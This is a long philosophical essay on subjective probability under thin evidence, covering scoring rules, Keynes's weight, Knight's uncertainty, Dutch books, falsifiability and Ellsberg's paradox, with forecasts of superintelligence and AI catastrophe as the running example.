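# Probabilities for unverifiable futures when evidence is thin, and when to hold no position

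## What is a credence, and what makes evidence thin?

A credence, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People have credences about tomorrow's weather and the next election, and also about things that have never happened and that nobody may ever be able to check. A current example is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for more than a century over what credences mean, what evidence could support them, and whether someone who knows little about a question should answer it at all.

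The statements "there is a 17% chance of rain tomorrow" and "there is a 17% chance that superintelligence will be built" give the same probability, but they are based on very different evidence.

The US National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines the percentage in a rain forecast as the probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. A 17% forecast does not mean that rain will cover 17% of the county or fall for 17% of the day. The forecaster multiplies their confidence that rain will arrive by the fraction of the area they expect it to cover, so someone 34% sure of rain over half the county would give 17%. By the end of the day a rain gauge shows whether it rained, and the next morning the forecaster makes a new forecast. The US Weather Bureau began a nationwide programme of these forecasts, with statistical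 guidance, in 1966, according to the American Meteorological Society's *probability of precipitation (POP)*. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from US programmes that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

The statement about superintelligence has almost none of this support. It has no date, so little short of a proof of impossibility or the end of civilisation could show it to be false, since somebody might still build superintelligence the next year. It also has no agreed test, so two competent judges could examine the same system and disagree over whether it "far exceeds" the best humans. There are no earlier cases to count. The speaker has somehow combined arguments, some observed trends in AI and other people's opinions into a number.

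### Credence, frequency and chance

The word "probability" covers several things, which can have different values without contradicting each other. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The relative frequency of heads, meaning the share of cases in a given group that have that result, is 0.9. The physical chance of heads on each toss is still 0.5, because chance is a feature of the coin and the tossing, whatever anyone believes about them. A person who has watched all ten tosses and suspects that the coin is bent may have a credence of 0.7 that the next one will be heads.

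Anyone can check a frequency by counting, but it is hard to apply one to a single event. Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* that a coin tossed only once has a relative frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Each election or war happens only once. The probability also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate it. Hájek's chance of living to 80 looks different depending on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and frequencies alone do not determine which group is right.

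Physical chance does attach to single events, such as the decay of one atom. Where people know the chance, it should normally fix their credence. The philosopher David Lewis wrote this down as the Principal Principle, which in simplified form is

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Under this principle, a rational person's initial credence in A, given only that the chance of A is x, is x. It doesn't apply to someone who has already seen the outcome, such as how a coin landed. Nobody knows the physical chance that people will build superintelligence, if there is such a chance, so the principle doesn't help us set a credence for it.

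The 17% is a credence in both the statement about rain and the one about superintelligence, but only the forecaster's is based on long records of frequencies. Many philosophers tie a person's credences to the bets that person would regard as fair, and say that credences should follow the rules of probability, but those rules allow many different credences in the same claim. Some philosophers therefore add evidential probability, which is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone's confidence matches it. Hájek quotes Timothy Williamson's case of a scientific law that is improbable on present evidence even though its physical chance of being true is 1. Not everyone accepts that evidential probabilities exist, but people seem to rely on something like them when they tell others that they are more confident than their evidence warrants.

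### Grading a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on fifty days is well calibrated at 20% if it rains on ten of them. In an early check of calibration, Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and only half of those at 80% or more. It rained more often as the stated probability rose, but the high probabilities were much too high.

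Calibration alone is a weak test. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every morning is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known.

The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 17% forecast of rain scores (0.17 − 0)² ≈ 0.03 on a dry day and (0.17 − 1)² ≈ 0.69 on a wet one, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many days. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, since it rained on three of the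 ten occasions.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 17% forecast, it is −ln 0.83 ≈ 0.19 on a dry day and −ln 0.17 ≈ 1.77 on a wet one. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. A person who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of infinity.

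Under either rule, forecasters expect their best score from stating their actual credence. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.17 expects a Brier score of about 0.141 from saying 17%, 0.158 from saying 30%, and 0.17 from saying 0%, so both hedging and exaggerating make the expected score worse. But neither rule can score a forecast until the outcome is known, so the 17% for superintelligence can't be scored yet. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. A wet day gives the 17% forecaster a poor score, even though about one such day in six should be wet.

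### Keynes and Knight on thin evidence

A forecast can be scored only after the outcome is known. Someone who must decide now how far to rely on a probability would want to know how much evidence went into it, and the probability alone does not show this.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity weight. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treated a probability as a relation between a claim and some evidence, which depended on the balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence. Weight depended on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

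His illustration uses two urns. A person knows that one holds black and white balls in equal numbers, but doesn't know the proportion in the other and has no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is ½ from each, yet the evidence behind the first ½ has more weight. This difference affects how the probabilities respond to new evidence. Suppose someone draws ten balls from one of the urns, putting each one back, and eight are white. The probability that the next ball is white stays at ½ if it is the first urn, but if it is the second, a person who began by treating every proportion as equally likely should now move to 9/12, or 0.75.

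In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander says he would give a probability of 0.001% both to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of careful studies support his answer about vaccines, while his answer about monkey blood rests only on the fact that nobody has ever proposed the idea and that it would be odd if true. Alexander sees no fault in this, since a probability describes the balance between outcomes and anyone who cares about the evidence can ask. That is consistent with Keynes, though in practice people often see a number without being able to ask the person who gave it.

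Thin evidence is evidence of low weight. Weight doesn't depend on how strongly the evidence favors one side, so thin evidence can all point one way and plentiful evidence can be evenly balanced. More weight also doesn't always mean a narrower margin of error. Keynes imagines a quantity that might be anything from 5 to 9, and new evidence that rules out 6 and 7. We then know more, but the remaining possibilities may be further from the best guess than before.

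Weight is much easier to define than to measure. Keynes could compare the weight of two bodies of evidence with confidence only when both bore on the same claim and one contained everything in the other and more. So someone who remembers all of last year's evidence about superintelligence and has since learned more can say that their evidence now has more weight, but it is far from clear how they would compare it with their evidence about the next election. Peden (2018) observes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that there is still no generally accepted measure, and defends one that uses the width of a range of probabilities. Keynes also doubted how much practical use the idea had. It seems to imply that people should gather more evidence before acting, but he could find no principle for when to stop.

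Keynes came back to the subject as an economist. In the *General Theory* he warned against giving much weight to "very uncertain" matters, and added in a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from that footnote. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, explained what he did mean with a list of examples. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention are all uncertain. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about these: "We simply do not know." Tomorrow's rain and the invention of superintelligence would fall at opposite ends of that list. Keynes wrote that people still have to act,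 so they behave as if they had done the calculation, mostly by assuming that the present will continue and by copying each other. He thought opinions formed in this way were liable to sudden and violent change.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921), published in the same year as Keynes's *Treatise*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. Knight's standard example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer makes an estimate, then estimates how good it is, and bases the decision on both.

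Knight gives critics a reason to ask where a number came from, but he did not show that no number belongs in such cases. Writers on AI sometimes cite him as if he had. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against probabilities of AI catastrophe, presents risk and uncertainty as different in kind. Knight did think that they had radically different effects on an economy, and he called it misleading to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. But in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he also describes gradations between a well-sorted group of fire risks and a wholly unique judgement, and doubts that anyone ever meets a case with no basis of comparison at all. He even held that for someone facing a single case on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

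### Three complaints about the number

People who object to a probability like 17% for superintelligence may have any of three complaints. They may think the number is meaningless, or that it has a meaning but lacks adequate support. Or they may think that someone with so little evidence should not yet hold a position, meaning a settled answer that they treat as their own and reason from.

People easily confuse what a probability means, how well it is supported, and how it should be used, especially in arguments over "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or some comparable catastrophe. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, two speakers argue that it is invalid to assign doom scenarios a probability because they rely on unknown mechanisms. Unknown mechanisms are a good reason to doubt the support for a number, but they do not make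 it meaningless. *Not Even Wrong* argues that a P(doom) cannot be wrong about the world, then points to the lack of a reference class, and then advises people to stop using such figures in expected value calculations. The first point concerns meaning, the second support, and the third use. The same essay treats AI risk as well worth attention.

Each complaint can be right where the others are wrong. Suppose an engineer finds deep cracks in a bridge's main girder and reports that the bridge is "17% safe". Nobody can tell what that means without a load, a period and a kind of failure. But the engineer has plenty of evidence and is right to hold the position that lorries should stay off the bridge, so only the complaint about the number's meaning applies.

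Alexander's 0.001% for monkey blood has the opposite problem. The figure's meaning is clear enough, but nothing in his evidence favours it over 0.01% or 0.0001%. He can still settle on "no" and reason from that answer, because every figure in that range leads to it. So thin evidence does not by itself require anyone to suspend judgement.

A doctor might have thousands of hospital records showing that 45% of patients with a certain scan result turn out to have a certain disease. That 45% has a clear meaning and excellent support, but the doctor would still be wrong to settle on a diagnosis when a biopsy result is due in two days.

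All three complaints can be made against the statement about superintelligence, and they need different answers. Adding a date, agreeing on a test and specifying which sense of "feasible" is meant would remove much of its vagueness. These changes would not satisfy a critic who thinks a probability nobody can check gives us no information about the world.

Better wording would not strengthen the evidence, which is also the weak point of related P(doom) figures. These estimates rest on theory and expert judgement, with no standard method behind them, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the figure into four component probabilities, each with a specific role in an economic model. It openly describes the values it gives them as "rough numerical guesses" and makes no prediction.

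Alexander replies to critics that AI probabilities are indeed "lightly held", but that a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. This reply has some force against the complaint about meaning, and it openly concedes part of the complaint about support. It doesn't resolve the question of holding a position, because someone can tell a friend "17%, lightly held" and still have no settled answer on whether people will build superintelligence.

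## Does a probability mean anything if it can never be checked?

People who call a probability like 17% for superintelligence meaningless usually point out that nobody can check it. A claim may be uncheckable for several reasons, and some of them undermine the probability much more than others.

### Four obstacles to checking

Some forecasts can be checked, but only after a long wait. "People will land on Mars before 2050" has a date and a fairly clear test, so anyone alive in 2050 can score the probabilities people give it today. By then the forecaster may be dead, and the score will come too late to help anyone decide whom to trust this year.

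Other claims can be settled in only one direction. A working superintelligence would prove that superintelligence is feasible, but a century of failure would not prove it infeasible. Claims about permanence are even harder to check. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a common definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The definition requires a moment after which humanity never recovers. No finite stretch of history can confirm such a loss, because a ruined civilisation might still recover the following year. No finite stretch can rule it out either, because a civilisation that recovers can later collapse for good.

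A third obstacle is that some events would leave nobody to check the forecast. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes the same problem for the past: we could never discover that a catastrophe had permanently wiped out life on Earth, because we would not be here. Thomas argues, against several other writers, that this does not make the historical record a biased guide to such risks. The lack of survivors does, however, distort scoring. People can score "AI will kill everyone before 2100" only if it turns out to be false, so a forecast of 0% gets the best score every time anyone scores it, however great the danger was.

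Finally, a claim may be too vague for any outcome to settle. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several definitions of existential catastrophe. Some depend on how things actually turn out, and others on the prospects humanity loses at the time, which might mean its potential or its expected value. Two people who both put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10% may therefore be making different claims. Here the complaint about meaning is correct, and they need a more precise question before they argue about the number.

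If people agreed on a test for superintelligence and a deadline such as 2100, time would be the only obstacle left.

### Credence and choice

If nobody can compare a credence with an outcome, what does the number describe? Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of subjective probability, all connected credences with how a person would choose.

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a person's degree of belief as a disposition to act, which others could measure by seeing which wagers the person would accept. He used claims that the person did not care about for their own sake, so that hope would not be mistaken for belief.

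*On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) sets out the rules of a game that de Finetti designed for a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if a certain claim is true. The gambler then chooses whether to buy or sell tickets at that price, and how many. The bookmaker can't refuse, so the safest price is one at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell. That price is the bookmaker's credence, so a price of 17 cents means a credence of 0.17. The stakes are small so that winning or losing doesn't change how much the bookmaker cares about another dollar.

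Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. He proved that anyone whose preferences among actions follow certain rules chooses as if weighing the value of each outcome by its probability.

Readers often take these theories to define credence by betting behaviour. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure an opinion a person already has. If so, a person may have a credence even when a bet fails to measure it.

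### A sure loss and a worse score

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that people will build superintelligence by 2100, and a credence of 0.6 that they won't. This person should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if people build it by then, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if they don't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one pays, so the buyer loses $0.20 whatever happens.

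Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and they call credences that break the rules of probability incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that anyone whose betting prices break those rules is open to a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the betting prices obey the rules.

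Someone with incoherent credences can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek adds that the same prices make a sure gain possible, since a person who sells both tickets at $0.60 takes in $1.20 and pays out only $1. The real problem must therefore be the prices themselves rather than the lost money. This person prices the two tickets at $1.20 together, but they are worth exactly $1 however things turn out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

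De Finetti later dropped the bookmaker, because two people trying to outwit each other have reasons to hide their real credences. He used a penalty based on the Brier score instead. If people build superintelligence by 2100, the penalty for the pair 0.6 and 0.6 is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If they do not, the two terms swap places and the total is again 0.52. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better in both cases. Berkovitz finds these replacement credences by dividing each original credence by the sum of the two, which here gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

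No other pair beats a coherent pair in this way. For example, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 get a penalty of 0.18 if people build superintelligence and 0.98 if they don't. Any pair with a lower penalty in one case has a higher one in the other.

This second argument needs only that the claim is true or false and that being closer to the truth is better, so it holds even if no one ever pays a bet or learns the score. The philosopher James Joyce developed an argument of this kind in 1998 to show that the rules of probability have a basis in accuracy as well as in prudence. Berkovitz doubts that the distance from a single outcome measures how useful a credence was, since someone who was certain and right always gets the best score, even if they were only lucky. That is a fair criticism of the Brier score as a measure of usefulness, but the pair 0.6 and 0.6 is still further from the truth than 0.5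 and 0.5.

### The bet that can never be paid

De Finetti did not give probabilities to claims that nobody could check. He called something an event only if the circumstances in which people would count it as verified or disproved "have been fixed in advance". Flaminio and colleagues turn this into a formal theory in which a claim and its negation both have a value of 0 if the people betting can never learn which is true. These zeros are sensible as prices, because nobody should pay for a ticket they can never cash, but they would be very strange as credences, since they would mean having no confidence in either the claim or its negation.

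Berkovitz points out that if bets on a claim are never settled, someone with credences of 0.6 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation loses no more than someone with 0.5 in each, so the bets don't penalize incoherence. De Finetti's version of the Brier penalty also left out unverifiable claims. But he thought verifiability came in degrees, and he accepted some highly theoretical kinds of verifiability.

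Suppose instead that people pay for their tickets in advance. Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, builds on Gilbert Harman's observation that a ticket pays when people discover that a claim is true, which may be long after it becomes true, or never. His example is a pair of bets on whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted, was guilty of murder. Even if the winner also receives interest, a bettor may sensibly offer less than 50 cents for each ticket, because the truth may never come out. The argument that such prices guarantee a loss fails here because it assumes that one of the tickets must eventually pay. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* applies the point to mathematics, where an open conjecture might never be proved or disproved.

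Weatherson rebuilds probability on intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not automatically true. The probabilities of a claim and its negation can then add up to less than 1, but never to more. Assigning 0.4 to each becomes acceptable, but assigning 0.6 to each is still a mistake, because someone who buys bets on both at those prices, that each pay $1 if won, spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1.

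Low prices do not have to mean low credences, though. If a bettor is 70% confident of a claim and thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth will come out, whether or not the claim is true, they should pay $0.35 for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is shown to be true, and $0.15 for one that pays $1 if it is shown to be false. Dividing $0.35 by the total of $0.50 gives their credence of 0.7.

This calculation fails if people can discover only one of the answers. A ticket on "nobody will ever build superintelligence" can never pay out, so it is worthless even to someone who is almost sure the claim is true. A ticket on human extinction is also worthless, however likely the buyer thinks extinction is. Paying the pessimist first avoids the second problem. Ignoring interest, someone who gives a 20% chance to extinction by 2100 would break even by taking $1 now and promising to repay $1.25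 if humanity survives.

Another approach is to compare the claim to a lottery with known odds. A questioner offers someone a choice between a prize if the claim is true and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The questioner then changes the number of red balls until the person has no preference. If this happens at 17 red balls, the person's credence is 0.17. The person doesn't have to name a price, and the value of the prize doesn't affect the answer because both options offer the same prize.

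But people can collect the prize for the claim only if they learn that it is true. To make the two bets equal, we could draw the ball now, seal the result in an envelope, and open it only if people learn whether the claim is true. This works well enough for a crime that may never be solved, but not for "somebody will build superintelligence one day". We would open that envelope only after somebody had built superintelligence, and by then the ticket on the claim would have won, so everyone would choose that ticket, even over an urn with 99 red balls.

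We can still ask, without offering a prize, whether a person is more confident that somebody will build superintelligence or that a ball drawn from an urn with 17 red balls in 100 will be red. De Finetti also began one of his accounts of probability with comparisons that didn't involve money. The comparison gives "17%" a clear meaning, but the answer is weaker evidence of what the person really thinks than it would be with a prize, because they lose nothing by answering carelessly.

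A probability that can never be checked can also still guide choices. Someone who leaves money in a will to prepare for a distant disaster will never learn whether it came, but their credence still affects how much they leave. The preparations will help or be wasted whether or not the giver finds out, whereas a bookmaker pays only when there is proof.

### The falsifiability objection

Many critics think none of this is enough. Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency that a result approaches in an endless series of similar cases, so he held that a single event has no probability. Karl Popper allowed objective probabilities for single events, as tendencies of a physical set-up, but he rejected degrees of belief as a basis for science. He held that a scientific claim must risk being refuted by observation. His followers call themselves critical rationalists.

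Masrani applies this outlook to AI in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from experts' views and gives about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%, and a third claiming that it is more than a thousand times greater than a half. The exchange teaches us nothing, Masrani argues, because anyone can make up a number and defend it this way. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics professionally and accepts probabilities that measurements or simulations constrain, but thinks that without such data, a probability measures only how confident the speaker feels. For Masrani, a good forecasting record doesn't change this, because it shows the same thing a pub quiz could, which is how far to trust the forecaster's feeling of certainty.

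The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a claim gives us no information about the world if nothing in the world could show it to be wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. But if someone gives an AI catastrophe a 30% chance, neither a catastrophe nor a good outcome would show that 30% was wrong.

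Taken strictly, this would rule out every probability between 0 and 1, including a 17% chance of rain, because a single outcome can't refute any of them. De Finetti accepted that even a scientific theory that gives probabilities can't be refuted, because every result it allows for remains possible. *Not Even Wrong* does accept a good forecaster's 17% for a ceasefire, because the same person's hundreds of other forecasts have proved well calibrated. The AI number lacks a set of similar forecasts that people have checked, so it is poorly supported but not meaningless.

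We can also use evidence to correct a probability before the event happens. Nobody has seen a particular asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can track its orbit and revise the chance of a collision. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses this example and then argues that AI is different, because the evidence so far fits rival views equally well. Suppose a new AI model finds many security flaws. Some people will conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it and raise their estimate of the danger. Others will expect the discovery to lead to regulation and lower theirs. This is a better argument than the one from falsifiability, since it explains why evidence might fail to bring people's estimates closer together.

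Years of safe AI can help decide between two views of its risk if the views predict different things for those years. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year gives thirty safe years a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, while someone who puts it at 0.1% a year gives them about 97%. Thirty safe years would therefore favour the second view by about 23 to 1. They would not separate two people who expect no danger until superintelligence exists and disagree only about what happens then. The post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not erase the differences between people's starting views, because that is true only of views that predict the same thing for the whole thousand years.

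### Clear communication and forecasting skill

In a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post defending such probabilities, Scott Alexander first argues that percentages express likelihood more clearly than ordinary words do. Suppose experts report that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but reaching Andromeda would require entirely new physics. The experts could invent more grades of "unlikely" and hope that everyone understood them the same way, or they could use percentages, which give a hundred grades in an order that everyone knows. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but the word "unlikely" covers both.

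This argument works just as well for claims that nobody can check. A listener who can learn something about what the team thinks from "very unlikely" should presumably be able to learn something from "about 5%" too. Alexander also denies that numbers replace arguments. He compares mentioning that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe with mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming, since both remarks point to reasoning that the listener can go and read. I would add that the reasoning has to exist, and Masrani's imaginary expert who gives 0.00001% has published none.

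A number gives information about the world as well as the speaker only if the speaker's confidence responds to the world. Alexander's example is skilled forecasting. Suppose that Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. The team is well calibrated, and other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure. The number rises and falls with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks we should call such a number the chance of the event, but if critics object to the word, he would accept "shmrobability". He gives shmrobabilities of 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and tells readers to treat them exactly like probability estimates.

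The argument moves too quickly from impeachment to AI, because most of what made the 17% special is missing. A record on short-range political questions does not show skill at forecasting AI. Well-informed people also disagree, and *Not Even Wrong* reports estimates of AI catastrophe from 0% to 99%. Traders cannot check the number against the outcome before 2100, and news about AI raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. The Mars forecast is in a better position, since engineers know a lot about rockets and everyone will see the answer by 2050. Alexander's argument from skill therefore gets weaker as questions get harder to check, but his argument from communication does not.

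Forecasters can partly close this gap by making nearer-term predictions from the same view. *Not Even Wrong* praises researchers who bet early on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. If those bets had failed, anyone whose confidence in superintelligence depended on scaling would have had a reason to lower it. Their success supports the prediction of superintelligence only to the extent that there is a good argument that scaling leads to it.

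Masrani also resists the step because superintelligence depends on knowledge that people do not yet have, whereas comets and volcanic eruptions will presumably come whether or not we learn more about them. Masrani, following Popper, thinks this rules out probabilistic forecasts of superintelligence. It is a good reason for caution, but people can be more confident that a discovery will come this century than tomorrow without knowing what the discovery will be.

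### What coherence leaves open

Ramsey separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic", and coherence belongs to the lesser one. Coherence can still expose mistakes about claims that nobody will ever check. Someone who gives a 10% chance that people will ever build superintelligence, and a 15% chance that people will build one and it will destroy humanity, has made an error that anyone can see today, because the second event can't happen without the first. Coherence also rules out the answer of Masrani's third expert, because no probability can be greater than 1. But it gives no reason to prefer Ord's one in two to the second expert's 0.00001%.

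Coherence does not guarantee calibration either. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post criticising the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of ideal reasoning, points out that every coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, even one who is badly wrong. In simple problems, a coherent forecaster who starts by giving the truth some probability will eventually reach it if the evidence keeps coming. There is no such guarantee for whether people will ever build superintelligence, because the evidence may never distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

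Berkovitz shows that de Finetti asked for much more than coherence, although critics often accuse him of allowing any coherent opinion. De Finetti told people to think about every aspect of a problem, compare it with other cases and look for the reasons behind other people's estimates. He also warned them not to treat a probability as arbitrary just because it was subjective. Berkovitz accepts that when there is too little information, even a careful person's probability may be partly arbitrary and of little or no use.

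## Can a single number show how little is known?

A partly arbitrary probability looks the same as a well-supported one. Scott Alexander gives three examples in Astral Codex Ten in which the probability of heads is 50%. The first is a fair coin. The second is a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side. The third may not be a coin at all. It could be a die, a roulette wheel or a US presidential election, and Alexander has sorted its outcomes into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which are which. He uses these examples to argue that a probability describes only the balance between outcomes.

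That is true of one probability for one toss. But new evidence would move the 50% further in some cases than in others, as with Keynes's two urns.

### How far a credence moves

If you are certain that a coin is fair, even ten heads in a row leave the probability of heads at 50%. Suppose instead that you think the coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but have no idea which side. The probability of heads is again 50%, but a single head raises it to 82%, and three heads in a row raise it to about 90%. An election happens only once, so you can't learn from repeated trials, but if you gave each of two parties a 50% chance because you knew nothing about them, those probabilities would still change when you learned which party was ahead in the polls.

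Statisticians often describe an unknown coin with a beta distribution, which spreads a person's credence over every possible bias. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of heads and tails already seen. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

Under Beta(1,1), every bias of a coin is equally likely. Someone who starts there and watches 98 tosses, half of them heads, ends up with Beta(50,50). Both distributions give a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss. Three heads in a row would raise that probability to 0.80 under Beta(1,1), but only to 53/103, or about 0.515, under Beta(50,50). In Keynes's terms, the balance of the evidence for Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), and the total a + b is a rough measure of its weight.

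The two priors give different probabilities for a run of heads even before anyone tosses the coin. Under Beta(1,1), the probability of three heads in a row is 0.25. Under Beta(50,50), it is about 0.129, close to the 0.125 for a coin known to be fair. So the weight of the evidence does affect a person's credences, just not the credence about a single toss. Philosophers call a credence resilient if it hardly changes in response to new evidence.

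This also works for questions that don't repeat. Suppose two people both give a 17% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2100. One expects next year's research to leave the figure between 16% and 18%. The other sees a one in four chance that it will rise to 50% and a three in four chance that it will fall to 6%. The second person's possible future credences also average 17%, but a listener should rely on that 17% much less. Resilience isn't quite the same as weight, because it also depends on what evidence is about to arrive. The doctor waiting for a biopsy result has plenty of evidence, but their credence is about to move a long way.

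### Ellsberg's marbles

People can therefore show how little they know by giving more than one ordinary probability. But many seem to want the difference to affect their choices too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and you can bet on its colour for a fixed prize.

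| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Winning marbles |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. If people choose the bet they think is more likely to win, those who prefer I to II must think red is more probable than blue. Yellow wins in both III and IV, so if they also prefer IV to III, they must think blue is more probable than red.

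Ellsberg also considered bets on two urns like Keynes's. A person who prefers to bet on the urn whose mix is known, whichever colour wins, acts as if each colour had less than a 50% chance in the other urn.

These people may not be making a mistake. They may suspect that whoever offers the bet has chosen the mixture to beat them. Economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think this suspicion explains the pattern without any departure from ordinary probability. Some later experiments also find the pattern less often than the early ones did.

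In reply to Ellsberg, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out a simple way to avoid the unknown mixture. The bettor flips a fair coin and bets on blue if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. The probability of winning is then exactly 1/3, the same as for red, however the 60 marbles are divided. This is a good answer for someone who can bet on either colour, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence, because the government can't use a coin flip to choose whether it would gain from superintelligence arriving or not arriving.

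### Fifty per cent and the cube factory

Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. This follows the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to all the possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probability depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Someone who divides the future into "people build superintelligence" and "they never do" gives superintelligence 50%, but if they split the first possibility into "this century" and "later", the probability rises to two thirds.

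The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed how serious this is with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of no more than 1 cm? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. These are exactly the cubes with faces of no more than 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so the answer is 1/4 if every area is equally likely. They are also exactly the cubes with a volume of no more than 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so the answer is 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

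Forecasts of AI can have the same problem. Suppose we know only that somebody will build superintelligence in 10 to 40 years. If every arrival time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it comes within 20 years is 1/3. We could just as well say that each year researchers will complete between 1/40 and 1/10 of the work that remains today. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

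Thin evidence doesn't always cause this trouble. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, but 50% is clearly right because odd and even numbers alternate. Elga then imagines a stranger in the street who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. We have no obvious symmetry or useful record of what strangers carry to help us estimate the chance that the next object is toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem equally hard to defend.

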